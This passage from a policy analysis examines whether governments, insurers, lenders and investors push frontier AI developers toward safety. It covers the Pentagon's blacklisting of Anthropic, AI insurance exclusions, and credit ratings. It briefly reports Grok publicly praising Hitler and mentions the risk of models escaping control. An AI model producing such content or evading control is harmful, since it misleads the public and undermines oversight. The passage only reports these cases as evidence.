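| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and this designation | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

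Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and did not let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with a company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic did not dispute.

The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. The majority considered it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. At the May hearing, he had worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to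 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions also apply to every large language model the Pentagon could buy instead. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats the law was meant to address.

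On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

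The Pentagon changed suppliers without waiting for the courts. Constantin reports that by 10 September it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. It expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even with its resources and a direct order from the president, the Pentagon needed more than six months, which suggests that an ordinary company might be slow to leave a developer whose model it uses widely.

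### Purchasing power serves the buyer's aims

The Pentagon did what supporters of market discipline want customers to do. It had a clear requirement, it could tell at once whether Anthropic accepted it, and it was willing to refuse a product it considered excellent. But it used this power to remove restrictions that Anthropic considered necessary for safety. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same evening that the government broke with Anthropic. Other developers could reasonably conclude that keeping such restrictions would cost them business.

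The two limits were Anthropic's own policy, and no international standard required them. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a developer that followed the Seoul commitments. Under an "any lawful use" term, a developer can still secure its model weights, test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework. The term conflicts with a voluntary standard when the standard requires a developer to restrict uses that the law allows. If a government insists on the term, a developer that follows that part of the standard breaches its contract.

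A request for fewer restrictions can be sensible. In a milder case from 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Public health officials need to discuss dangerous diseases, so a safeguard designed for anonymous users may obstruct legitimate work. But most agencies notice a refusal immediately and may never see the misuse that the same safeguard prevents elsewhere, so their complaints will tend to push developers towards fewer refusals.

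### Buying from developers after safety failures

There seems to be no clear case of a government permanently dropping a frontier developer because of poor safety practice. The closest example is xAI, whose chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. In August, Wired reported that the US General Services Administration (GSA) had removed xAI from a planned purchasing agreement, apparently as a penalty for the posts. But in September, GSA signed an agreement that offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

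Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would join the department's networks, while regulators abroad were investigating sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. Officials may have judged that a chatbot's public posts revealed little about how a version for military analysts would behave. Still, if xAI could win and keep its contract despite such well-known failures, a company is unlikely to lose one for not filing a Hiroshima report.

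Many governments have banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app from official devices, mostly because they worried that China's government could obtain their data. DeepSeek also scored poorly in the *AI Safety Index*, but the bans would probably have applied to a careful Chinese developer too.

### How much money governments can withhold

Direct government contracts are a small part of a leading developer's income. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic put its revenue at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for at most about 0.7 percent of that. Developers have also sold to civilian agencies at symbolic prices, as when OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025. They were presumably hoping for later sales and a good reputation, and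 a threat to stop paying $1 would have had little effect.

The ban on dealings with contractors put far more money at risk than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Anthropic told the court that, if all the measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling.

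| | Amount per year | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% |
| Loss under all the measures, if it came to $2 billion | $2 billion | 14% |

Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place. Lin thought this reflected her injunction, which had blocked the measures since March. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale also warned that customers might delay purchases.

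A government that wanted safer AI could use its contractors in the same way, by requiring any company that sells it an AI product to build that product on a model from an audited developer. This would put much more of the developer's revenue at stake than the government's own subscriptions do. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the government could not use that law to forbid those companies from using an unaudited model for unrelated work. It would also have to keep the requirement even when the best model came from a developer that did not meet it.

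## Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits has money at stake in the developer's safety, which is rarely true of a customer. Insurers also have a long history of setting safety standards for other industries. In 1896, American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model building codes. Most state and local governments have put such codes into law, partly because insurers charge more where enforcement is lax, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Supporters of market discipline hope that insurers will do something similar for AI, but so far many insurers have been securing the right not to cover AI.

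### Price, conditions and refusal

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, attach safety conditions to its policy, or refuse to cover it.

A higher premium changes a developer's conduct only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones and the difference in premium exceeds the cost of being careful. If an insurer charges every developer the same, it does not reward safety, however high the premium is. Suppose safety work costing $10 million a year would cut a developer's premium from $8 million to $3 million. The developer would spend $10 million to save $5 million, so the lower premium alone would not justify the work.

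Conditions can be more specific. An insurer could require a developer to protect its model weights in a particular way, and refuse to pay for a theft if the developer had not done so. The condition has to be clear enough for a court to enforce, and the insurer has to check compliance or at least investigate claims. The insurer must also be willing to refuse to pay, which may drive away other clients.

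Refusing to insure a business works as a penalty when the business cannot operate without insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The loss of insurance was decisive because the ports required it, and insurers were acting on government orders. An AI developer can usually release a model without insurance. Some business customers require proof of insurance from suppliers, but a modest policy may satisfy them.

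All three tools depend on liability law. If no court would make a developer pay for a harm, the developer has no reason to insure against it and the insurer has no reason to prevent it.

### How insurance could reduce harm or increase it

A developer with insurance may take less care because the insurer will pay for its accidents. This moral hazard means insurance can make the public less safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a framework for deciding when the benefits of insurance outweigh this harm. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, which would gain from wider use of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

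The framework compares a firm's level of care before and after it buys insurance:

1. In an ideal world, a firm knows its risks and pays for all the harm it causes. It spends on safety until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm.
2. Background distortions push real firms away from that level. For example, a firm may expect a government rescue, be overconfident, or be judgment-proof, which means that it could not pay the full damages it might owe.
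3. Insurance adds moral hazard, which reduces care further. A higher policy limit generally makes this worse.
4. The insurer tries to prevent losses. It can leave the firm to pay part of each claim, adjust the premium to the firm's conduct, monitor it, or set conditions. It can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.
5. The net effect is positive if the insurer's efforts add more care than moral hazard takes away.

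Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but background distortions reduce this to $60 million. Once the developer buys insurance, moral hazard cuts another $15 million. If the insurer's checks and discounts add $30 million, the developer ends up spending $75 million, and insurance has helped. If they add only $5 million, spending falls to $50 million, and the public would have been safer without the insurance.

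Insurers can improve matters only where something else has already gone wrong. The standard example is a judgment-proof firm, which can ignore the part of a disaster that exceeds its assets. If the firm is insured, it has to pay a premium every year, so an accurate premium turns a remote loss into a present cost. But it has little reason to buy cover voluntarily for damages it would never have to pay. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents which found that firms with limited assets took less care, and that compulsory insurance could improve outcomes.

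Insurers may also be better placed than individual developers to fund research that benefits a whole industry. A developer that pays for a new safety method may see its rivals copy it, while an insurer that covers several developers would gain each time one of them used it. American car insurers funded crash safety research through an institute they set up in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

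Trout sees several of the same distortions in frontier AI, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. He expects insurers to be most useful against rare disasters that harm people other than the developer's customers. But he thinks this would require a specialist insurer covering a few major developers, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, and he does not expect such an insurer to form without government intervention. Even this favourable analysis therefore gives little support to the idea that insurers will discipline developers voluntarily.

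### The case against relying on insurers

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz give the main sceptical account in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout summarises their examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard or cooperate with each other, or that charged too little in order to gain customers. Some encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

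An insurer saves the same amount whether its client avoids an accident or avoids liability for one. If a developer's staff stop writing down their worries about a model, injured people have less evidence to use in court, so the insurer's expected payments fall. The model is still as dangerous as before, and it may become more dangerous because engineers learn less from earlier mistakes.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that it had largely failed to improve security. As CSIS describes their findings, insurers competed on price and coverage but imposed only shallow security requirements, which they enforced inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. These findings support Brundage's doubts about the precedent more than the favourable account by Tomei and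 colleagues.

Competition between insurers makes strict checks hard to sustain. If one insurer demands a month of testing and another asks for a short questionnaire, many clients will choose the questionnaire. Trout's proposal for a single specialist insurer would reduce this problem because developers would have no laxer insurer to turn to, though they could still go without insurance if it remained voluntary.

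CSIS is more optimistic. It argues that cyber insurers lacked shared incident records, common standards to check clients against, and ways to see clients' security, and that governments could help provide all three for AI. It also credits cyber insurers' questionnaires with shaping companies' security practices. This is compatible with the sceptics' account if companies adopted the measures listed in the questionnaires but those measures were inadequate. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves want regulators to require standard data on AI incidents rather than wait for insurers to collect it.

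Insurers of AI have less information than they would like. Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. Past losses are a poor guide because they vary so much. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

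The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS reports that AI failed three and raised significant problems on five. It failed one because clients know far more about their own use of AI than their insurers do. It failed another because a defect in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, making the largest possible loss too great.

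### The exclusions of 2026

An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from an insurance policy's coverage. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal gives Verisk's description of what each removes.

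| Form | Type of cover | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so if a shop's chatbot falsely accused a rival of fraud, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would leave the shop, not its insurer, to pay for the lawsuit. If the chatbot gave instructions that led a customer to injure himself, only CG 40 47 of the two would remove the cover. The third form applies to policies that cover harm from products a company has sold or work it has finished.

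Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition makes no exception for a model that has passed an audit or whose developer follows a safety standard.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and people who manage benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could have grounds to refuse a claim even if the company was wrongly accused of using AI.

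According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April, a rate CSIS takes from The Information. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

It is unclear how many insurers apply the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August, but each record does not necessarily represent a different insurer. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) described the exclusion as widespread in general liability insurance.

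Two days later, however, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers still had policies that did not mention AI. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells separate AI cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the Verisk forms immediately. The September report suggests that he was too confident. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the exclusions were still spreading by November and that most affected businesses had not checked their policies.

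Insurers also have reasons to avoid broad AI exclusions, since these make a policy less attractive when nearly every client uses AI. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that such clauses could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But insurers may soon have more options for refusing cover, because Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

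### Whether an exclusion rewards a safer developer

If an insurer excludes all generative AI, a business that buys a carefully tested model loses the same cover as one that buys the cheapest model available. Either business would have to stop using generative AI to get its cover back, so the exclusion puts some pressure on the whole industry but none on a particular developer to follow a safety standard.

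The clause may still have an indirect effect because it makes the business pay for its own AI accidents. Suppose a clinic can expect $20,000 a year in AI-related claims with a careless developer's model and $5,000 with a careful developer's. How much the clinic saves by choosing the careful developer depends on its insurance.

| Clinic's insurance | Who pays the claims | Clinic's yearly gain from the safer model |
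|---|---|---|
| Covers AI without pricing it | Insurer | None |
| Excludes AI | Clinic | $15,000 in avoided claims |
| Covers AI and prices each model accurately | Insurer | Up to $15,000 off the premium |

An exclusion can therefore give a customer more reason to choose a careful developer than an old policy that covers AI by accident does. Insurers call such accidental cover "silent", and it seems to be common. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

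The clinic may not respond to the exclusion, because it may not know that its policy has changed and probably can't tell which model would lead to fewer claims. It also considers only the claims it would have to pay itself. If a large claim would bankrupt the clinic, it has less reason to pay for safety, and the injured patient may receive nothing. An insurer that tested models and offered a discount for the safer one would give the clinic a simple number to act on, but that requires insurers willing to cover AI.

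### Policies that do cover AI

A small group of insurers and agencies sells cover specifically for AI. CSIS and Big "I" describe what several of them offer.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | Businesses with a particular system to insure |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulation | Businesses using AI |
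| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Companies that sell or use agents |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over matters such as errors, defamation and injury | Companies that use other firms' generative AI |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI |

Of the insurers, Munich Re links payment most clearly to a model's behaviour. It agrees with the client on a measure, such as an error rate, and pays if the system does worse than the agreed level. It has also insured a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool itself. This works because the tool has a narrow task and its errors can be counted. No comparable error rate measures the chance that a general model will help someone make a biological weapon.

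Other insurers ask about procedures. Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, and AIUC links its cover to its AIUC-1 certificate. Testudo, by contrast, planned to avoid invasive and time-consuming audits. This is convenient for clients, but sceptics of cyber insurance would recognise the problem of an insurer attracting business by checking less.

These policies are also small. Armilla covers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Testudo did not plan to cover AI developers at launch, because it expected their existing technology policies to cover them. The AXA XL policy is open to companies with their own models, but the losses it covers are mostly unrelated to the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. No insurer appears to offer a developer better terms for keeping those commitments or for filing a Hiroshima report.

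More insurers may enter the market as demand grows. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90 percent wanted AI cover, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Cyber insurance developed similarly, as insurers first excluded cyber risks and later sold specialist policies. But cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to become a major product, so developers may release many generations of models before insurers have comparable experience with AI.

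### How frontier developers are insured

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, on 26 October. In it, the company disclosed that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

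Companies include many warnings in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves against shareholders' claims that they did not disclose risks. The passage is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic considers a catastrophe. Its account of the insurance market is more credible because insurance professionals agree with it. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, has also said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide frontier models.

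Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised some uncapped indemnities, that insurance for its directors and officers was becoming more expensive, and that its insurance had not fully covered the $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The rising cost of directors' insurance is a kind of price penalty, but it may have little to do with safety, because a company preparing to go public faces a greater risk of shareholder lawsuits regardless of what its models do.

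Less is known about OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Aon had arranged up to $300 million of cover for the company's emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. A settlement as large as Anthropic's would be five times the reported $300 million. OpenAI was considering setting aside money for lawsuits from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

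A company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI did not have one at the time and was still evaluating its options. A captive has little independent reason to challenge its parent's safety practices. The parent still bears the losses, so it has an incentive to be careful, but it avoids an outsider who might demand an inspection. An outside insurer may still be involved if the captive passes on part of the risk.

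Insurers could not force a rich developer to stop by refusing to cover it. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The company could pay for many ordinary lawsuits without insurance, though it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. A smaller developer might find it much harder to do business without insurance.

Even an insurer that wants to reduce claims may concentrate on problems other than safety. In one study of AI lawsuits, the largest categories were patents, copyright and privacy, each making up 10 to 12 percent of cases. An insurer looking at those figures would ask where a developer got its training data before asking how it tests for dangerous capabilities.

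### A trillion-dollar loss and a billion-dollar policy

Policy limits greatly reduce an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the developer has $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $50 million a year. An insurer with a $1 billion policy limit expects to lose only $1 million a year.

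Now suppose that a safety measure would halve the chance of disaster.

| | Most it can lose | Expected yearly loss | Yearly gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |

The premium for this risk would have to cover the insurer's expected loss of $1 million, plus its expenses and profit. If the developer adopted the safety measure, the insurer could cut the premium by $500,000. This discount would raise the developer's total gain from $25 million to $25.5 million, an increase of 2 percent. If the measure cost $100 million a year, the developer would still lose money by adopting it, although society would gain $500 million.

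The insurer would also have little reason to inspect. Even if an inspection were certain to lead the developer to halve the risk, it would be worth at most $500,000 a year to the insurer. That might pay for the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, but not for the next level. It might be cheaper to charge a higher premium without inspecting.

Nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1 percent, and that uncertainty could affect the premium more than any discount for safety. If the chance were 1 percent, the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million. An insurer that could not tell which chance was right might charge for the higher one or refuse to cover the risk. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded in June 2026 that restricted access to frontier models had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

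In this example, the disaster would bankrupt the developer with or without insurance, so the policy does not create moral hazard by giving it a reason to be more careless about that disaster. Victims would receive $51 billion instead of $50 billion, about 5 percent of their losses either way.

The insurer would care more about a smaller accident. Suppose the developer also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, which the policy would cover in full. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $2.5 million. It would therefore have five times as much reason to inspect for the smaller accident as for the larger one, even though the larger one costs society 200 times as much in expectation. Moral hazard does matter here, because the insurer would pay damages that the developer could have paid itself.

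A higher limit would strengthen the insurer's interest. With a limit of $50 billion, the insurer would face the same expected loss from the disaster as the developer. Reported limits are far lower. OpenAI's is $300 million, which would give its insurers a combined expected loss of $300,000 a year from the same disaster.

The insurers of a developer's customers could lose more than the developer's own insurer. If 10,000 businesses used the same model and each had $1 million of cover, a single defect could cost their insurers $10 billion. Kalinich has warned that the industry cannot afford one developer's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Together, these insurers could justify an expensive inspection, but they have no contract with the developer entitling them to one. They could offer cheaper cover to businesses that choose audited models, but they would need to know which models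 their clients use, and CSIS reports that they often do not.

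## Investors and lenders

Insurers seem to have a few hundred million dollars at stake in a frontier developer. Investors and lenders have far more, and developers keep asking them for money to pay for computing power. But shareholders and lenders want different things from a developer, because shareholders can profit from a dangerous gamble on which lenders can only lose money.

### Why lenders are more cautious than shareholders

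A lender gets back its money plus the agreed interest, however well the borrower does. Shareholders own whatever remains after the company pays its debts. If the company fails, they lose what they paid for their shares but owe nothing more.

Suppose a developer owes $60 billion and has two plans. The careful plan would make the company worth $100 billion for certain. The rushed plan skips some safety work and has an equal chance of making the company worth $170 billion or $20 billion.

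| | Careful plan | Rushed plan succeeds | Rushed plan fails | Rushed plan on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100 billion | $170 billion | $20 billion | $95 billion |
| Lenders | $60 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Shareholders | $40 billion | $110 billion | $0 | $55 billion |

Rushing makes the company worth less on average, yet shareholders gain $15 billion because the lenders bear much of the loss. The lenders therefore have a reason to charge more, refuse the loan, or forbid the rushed plan in the loan agreement.

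Banks get most of their money from lenders and depositors, which is a main reason discipline in banking came largely from them. They lose heavily when a bank's gamble fails and get none of the extra profit when it succeeds. Many also lend for very short periods, so they can withdraw their money quickly.

If the developer in the example had little debt, say $6 billion, its lenders would be repaid in full under either plan and would have no reason to care which it chose. Shareholders would bear nearly all the losses, so they would prefer the careful plan, which would leave them with $94 billion instead of an average of $89 billion. But a larger payoff from the other plan could change their minds, and they would still ignore any harm to others that the company never has to pay for.

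### What developers and their suppliers borrow

Anthropic has borrowed little for its size. 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”*, reports that the company owed $6.2 billion at the end of June 2026, all to Amazon in convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculates that Amazon's notes convert into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share sale. Amazon is formally a lender, so it would normally gain little from a risky success, but these notes would let it gain much as a shareholder would.

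Other companies borrow to buy chips that they lease to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, announced a $35 billion deal of this kind in June with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. By October, banks were arranging a second deal, worth $60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). Broadcom supports $42 billion of it, and the other $18 billion is junior debt, which depends more directly on Anthropic's ability to pay.

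| Borrower | Reported sums | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $6.2 billion of notes in June 2026, and a $15 billion credit line | Amazon, and banks led by Morgan Stanley |
| Companies leasing chips to Anthropic | $35 billion in June 2026, and $60 billion more planned | Broadcom for most of it, junior lenders for the rest |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | About $29 billion of long-term debt in March 2026, and $25 billion of bonds in June, partly to replace earlier loans | Bondholders and other lenders |
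| Large US cloud companies | $115 billion of new debt in the first quarter of 2026 | Mostly bondholders |

The cloud companies borrowed more in those three months than in all of 2025, when they issued $70 billion of debt, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026).

Broadcom's backing probably makes lenders less interested in how Anthropic behaves. Many of the lenders the Financial Stability Forum consulted in 2000 gave little attention to bank supervision because they expected governments to rescue large banks. Lenders who rely on Broadcom can likewise study its finances instead of Anthropic's safety practices. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that only about $4.4 billion of the June deal exposed lenders directly to Anthropic's credit risk. Those lenders received a yield of about 8.5 percent, compared with 5.75 percent on the senior debt.

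xAI's lenders have even less reason to look at safety. Bloomberg (2026) reports that SpaceX used much of a large loan to pay off high-interest junk debt at Elon Musk's social media and AI companies. Lenders who once depended on xAI's own prospects now have a claim on a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its debts. Its final prospectus listed $900.9 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing power, infrastructure and leases, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Even before it sold shares, Anthropic had about twice that much in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A bank lending to it for a year would have little reason to worry about repayment unless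 a safety failure were very expensive.

Lenders could gain influence if a developer's growth slows before its larger bills come due. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some contracts require payment regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. A developer that urgently needed new loans would find it harder to refuse a lender's conditions, but most of those conditions would probably be financial.

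### What credit rating agencies examine

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. A rating of BBB− or above counts as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds prefer or are required to hold debt of that quality. Bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed for such ratings to get access to the large corporate bond market, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). If agencies counted compliance with safety standards in their ratings, developers would have a financial reason to comply.

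There is little sign that investors and lenders consider AI companies' safety practices. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter. KBRA estimated cash flow itself and used a risk score in place of a full financial model. None of the reported inputs concerned how Anthropic tests its models or protects their weights.

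The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published a rating of Anthropic by 23 November. Managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range, mainly because they doubted that Anthropic could easily pay for its commitments. One portfolio manager told Bloomberg that the rating would depend on those commitments, the company's short history and its circular dealings with suppliers, but did not mention catastrophic misuse or models escaping control.

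The agencies' views of SpaceX are also mostly financial. All three gave it investment-grade ratings on 18 June 2026, Reuters reported. S&P's doubts about SpaceX's AI business concerned heavy funding needs and intense competition, according to GMT8 Press. *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering* reports that Fitch considered Musk's control of the company a governance constraint. Less than a month after the ratings, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for safety. The ratings and the grade are compatible, because a company can be very likely to repay its bonds while taking risks with other people's safety.

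Some investors thought the rating agencies had judged SpaceX's finances too generously. Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB* reports that Sal Naro, an investor in corporate debt, saw a remarkable opportunity for shareholders over 10 to 20 years but thought the agencies were taking a favourable view of the nearer future. SpaceX's bonds fell in price soon after it sold them. Bond investors can evidently disagree with a rating and charge more interest, but the published concerns about SpaceX involved cash and debt.

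A developer can also affect the credit rating of a company that depends on it. S&P cut the cloud company Oracle to BBB− and called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for it, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. If OpenAI failed, Oracle could be left with data centres it couldn't fill. Oracle therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI avoiding a disaster that would ruin it. But S&P was worried about Oracle's dependence on one customer, and Oracle would also suffer if OpenAI slowed down to be careful.

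The closest thing to a safety criterion applies to companies that AI might harm. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in May 2026 S&P analysts wrote that AI models were getting better at cyberattacks, and linked companies' credit ratings to their defences. A hospital group with weak security could therefore pay more to borrow because developers have released models that help attackers. The developers would pay more only if rating agencies thought the attacks would cost the developers money too.

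### Whether loans contain safety terms

Besides raising the interest rate, lenders can write conditions, called covenants, into a loan and demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. A covenant could require a yearly outside audit or prompt notice of serious incidents.

The reported terms of Anthropic's $15 billion credit line are financial. The interest rate is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if Anthropic is rated A and 1.25 points above it at BBB−, according to 董. The banks would also release some guarantees and restrictions if at least two of the three largest rating agencies rated Anthropic investment grade. Loan agreements are often private, so lenders may have added unreported safety terms.

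Because the cost of this credit line depends on Anthropic's credit rating, Anthropic could pay more to borrow if rating agencies ever lowered ratings for poor safety practice. The increase would be small relative to its revenue. Falling from A to BBB− would cost Anthropic $75 million a year if it had borrowed the full $15 billion, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion.

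A small discount on interest could still pay for an audit. On the $18 billion of planned junior debt, a discount of 0.05 percentage points comes to $9 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. Lenders could therefore make such an audit worthwhile for Anthropic by offering this discount, if they thought the audit would reduce their expected losses by at least as much. However, no audit of this kind exists yet, and lenders may expect to lose little from the disasters it could help prevent.

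Share sales give investors another chance to set terms. In November 2026, seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of its shares in a private placement at the public offering price. They could have asked for safety commitments, but the published accounts mention none. The suppliers also earn more when Anthropic builds and runs more models, so a condition that slowed Anthropic down could reduce their sales.

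### Whether stock prices reflect AI risks

Investors don't need to write conditions to penalise a company. They can pay less for its shares. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tests whether companies whose shares are sensitive to news about AI risks have to offer investors a higher return. The study has five steps:

1. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained at least one term about AI and one about risk.
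2. Software grouped words that tended to appear together into 18 topics. Shen kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk.
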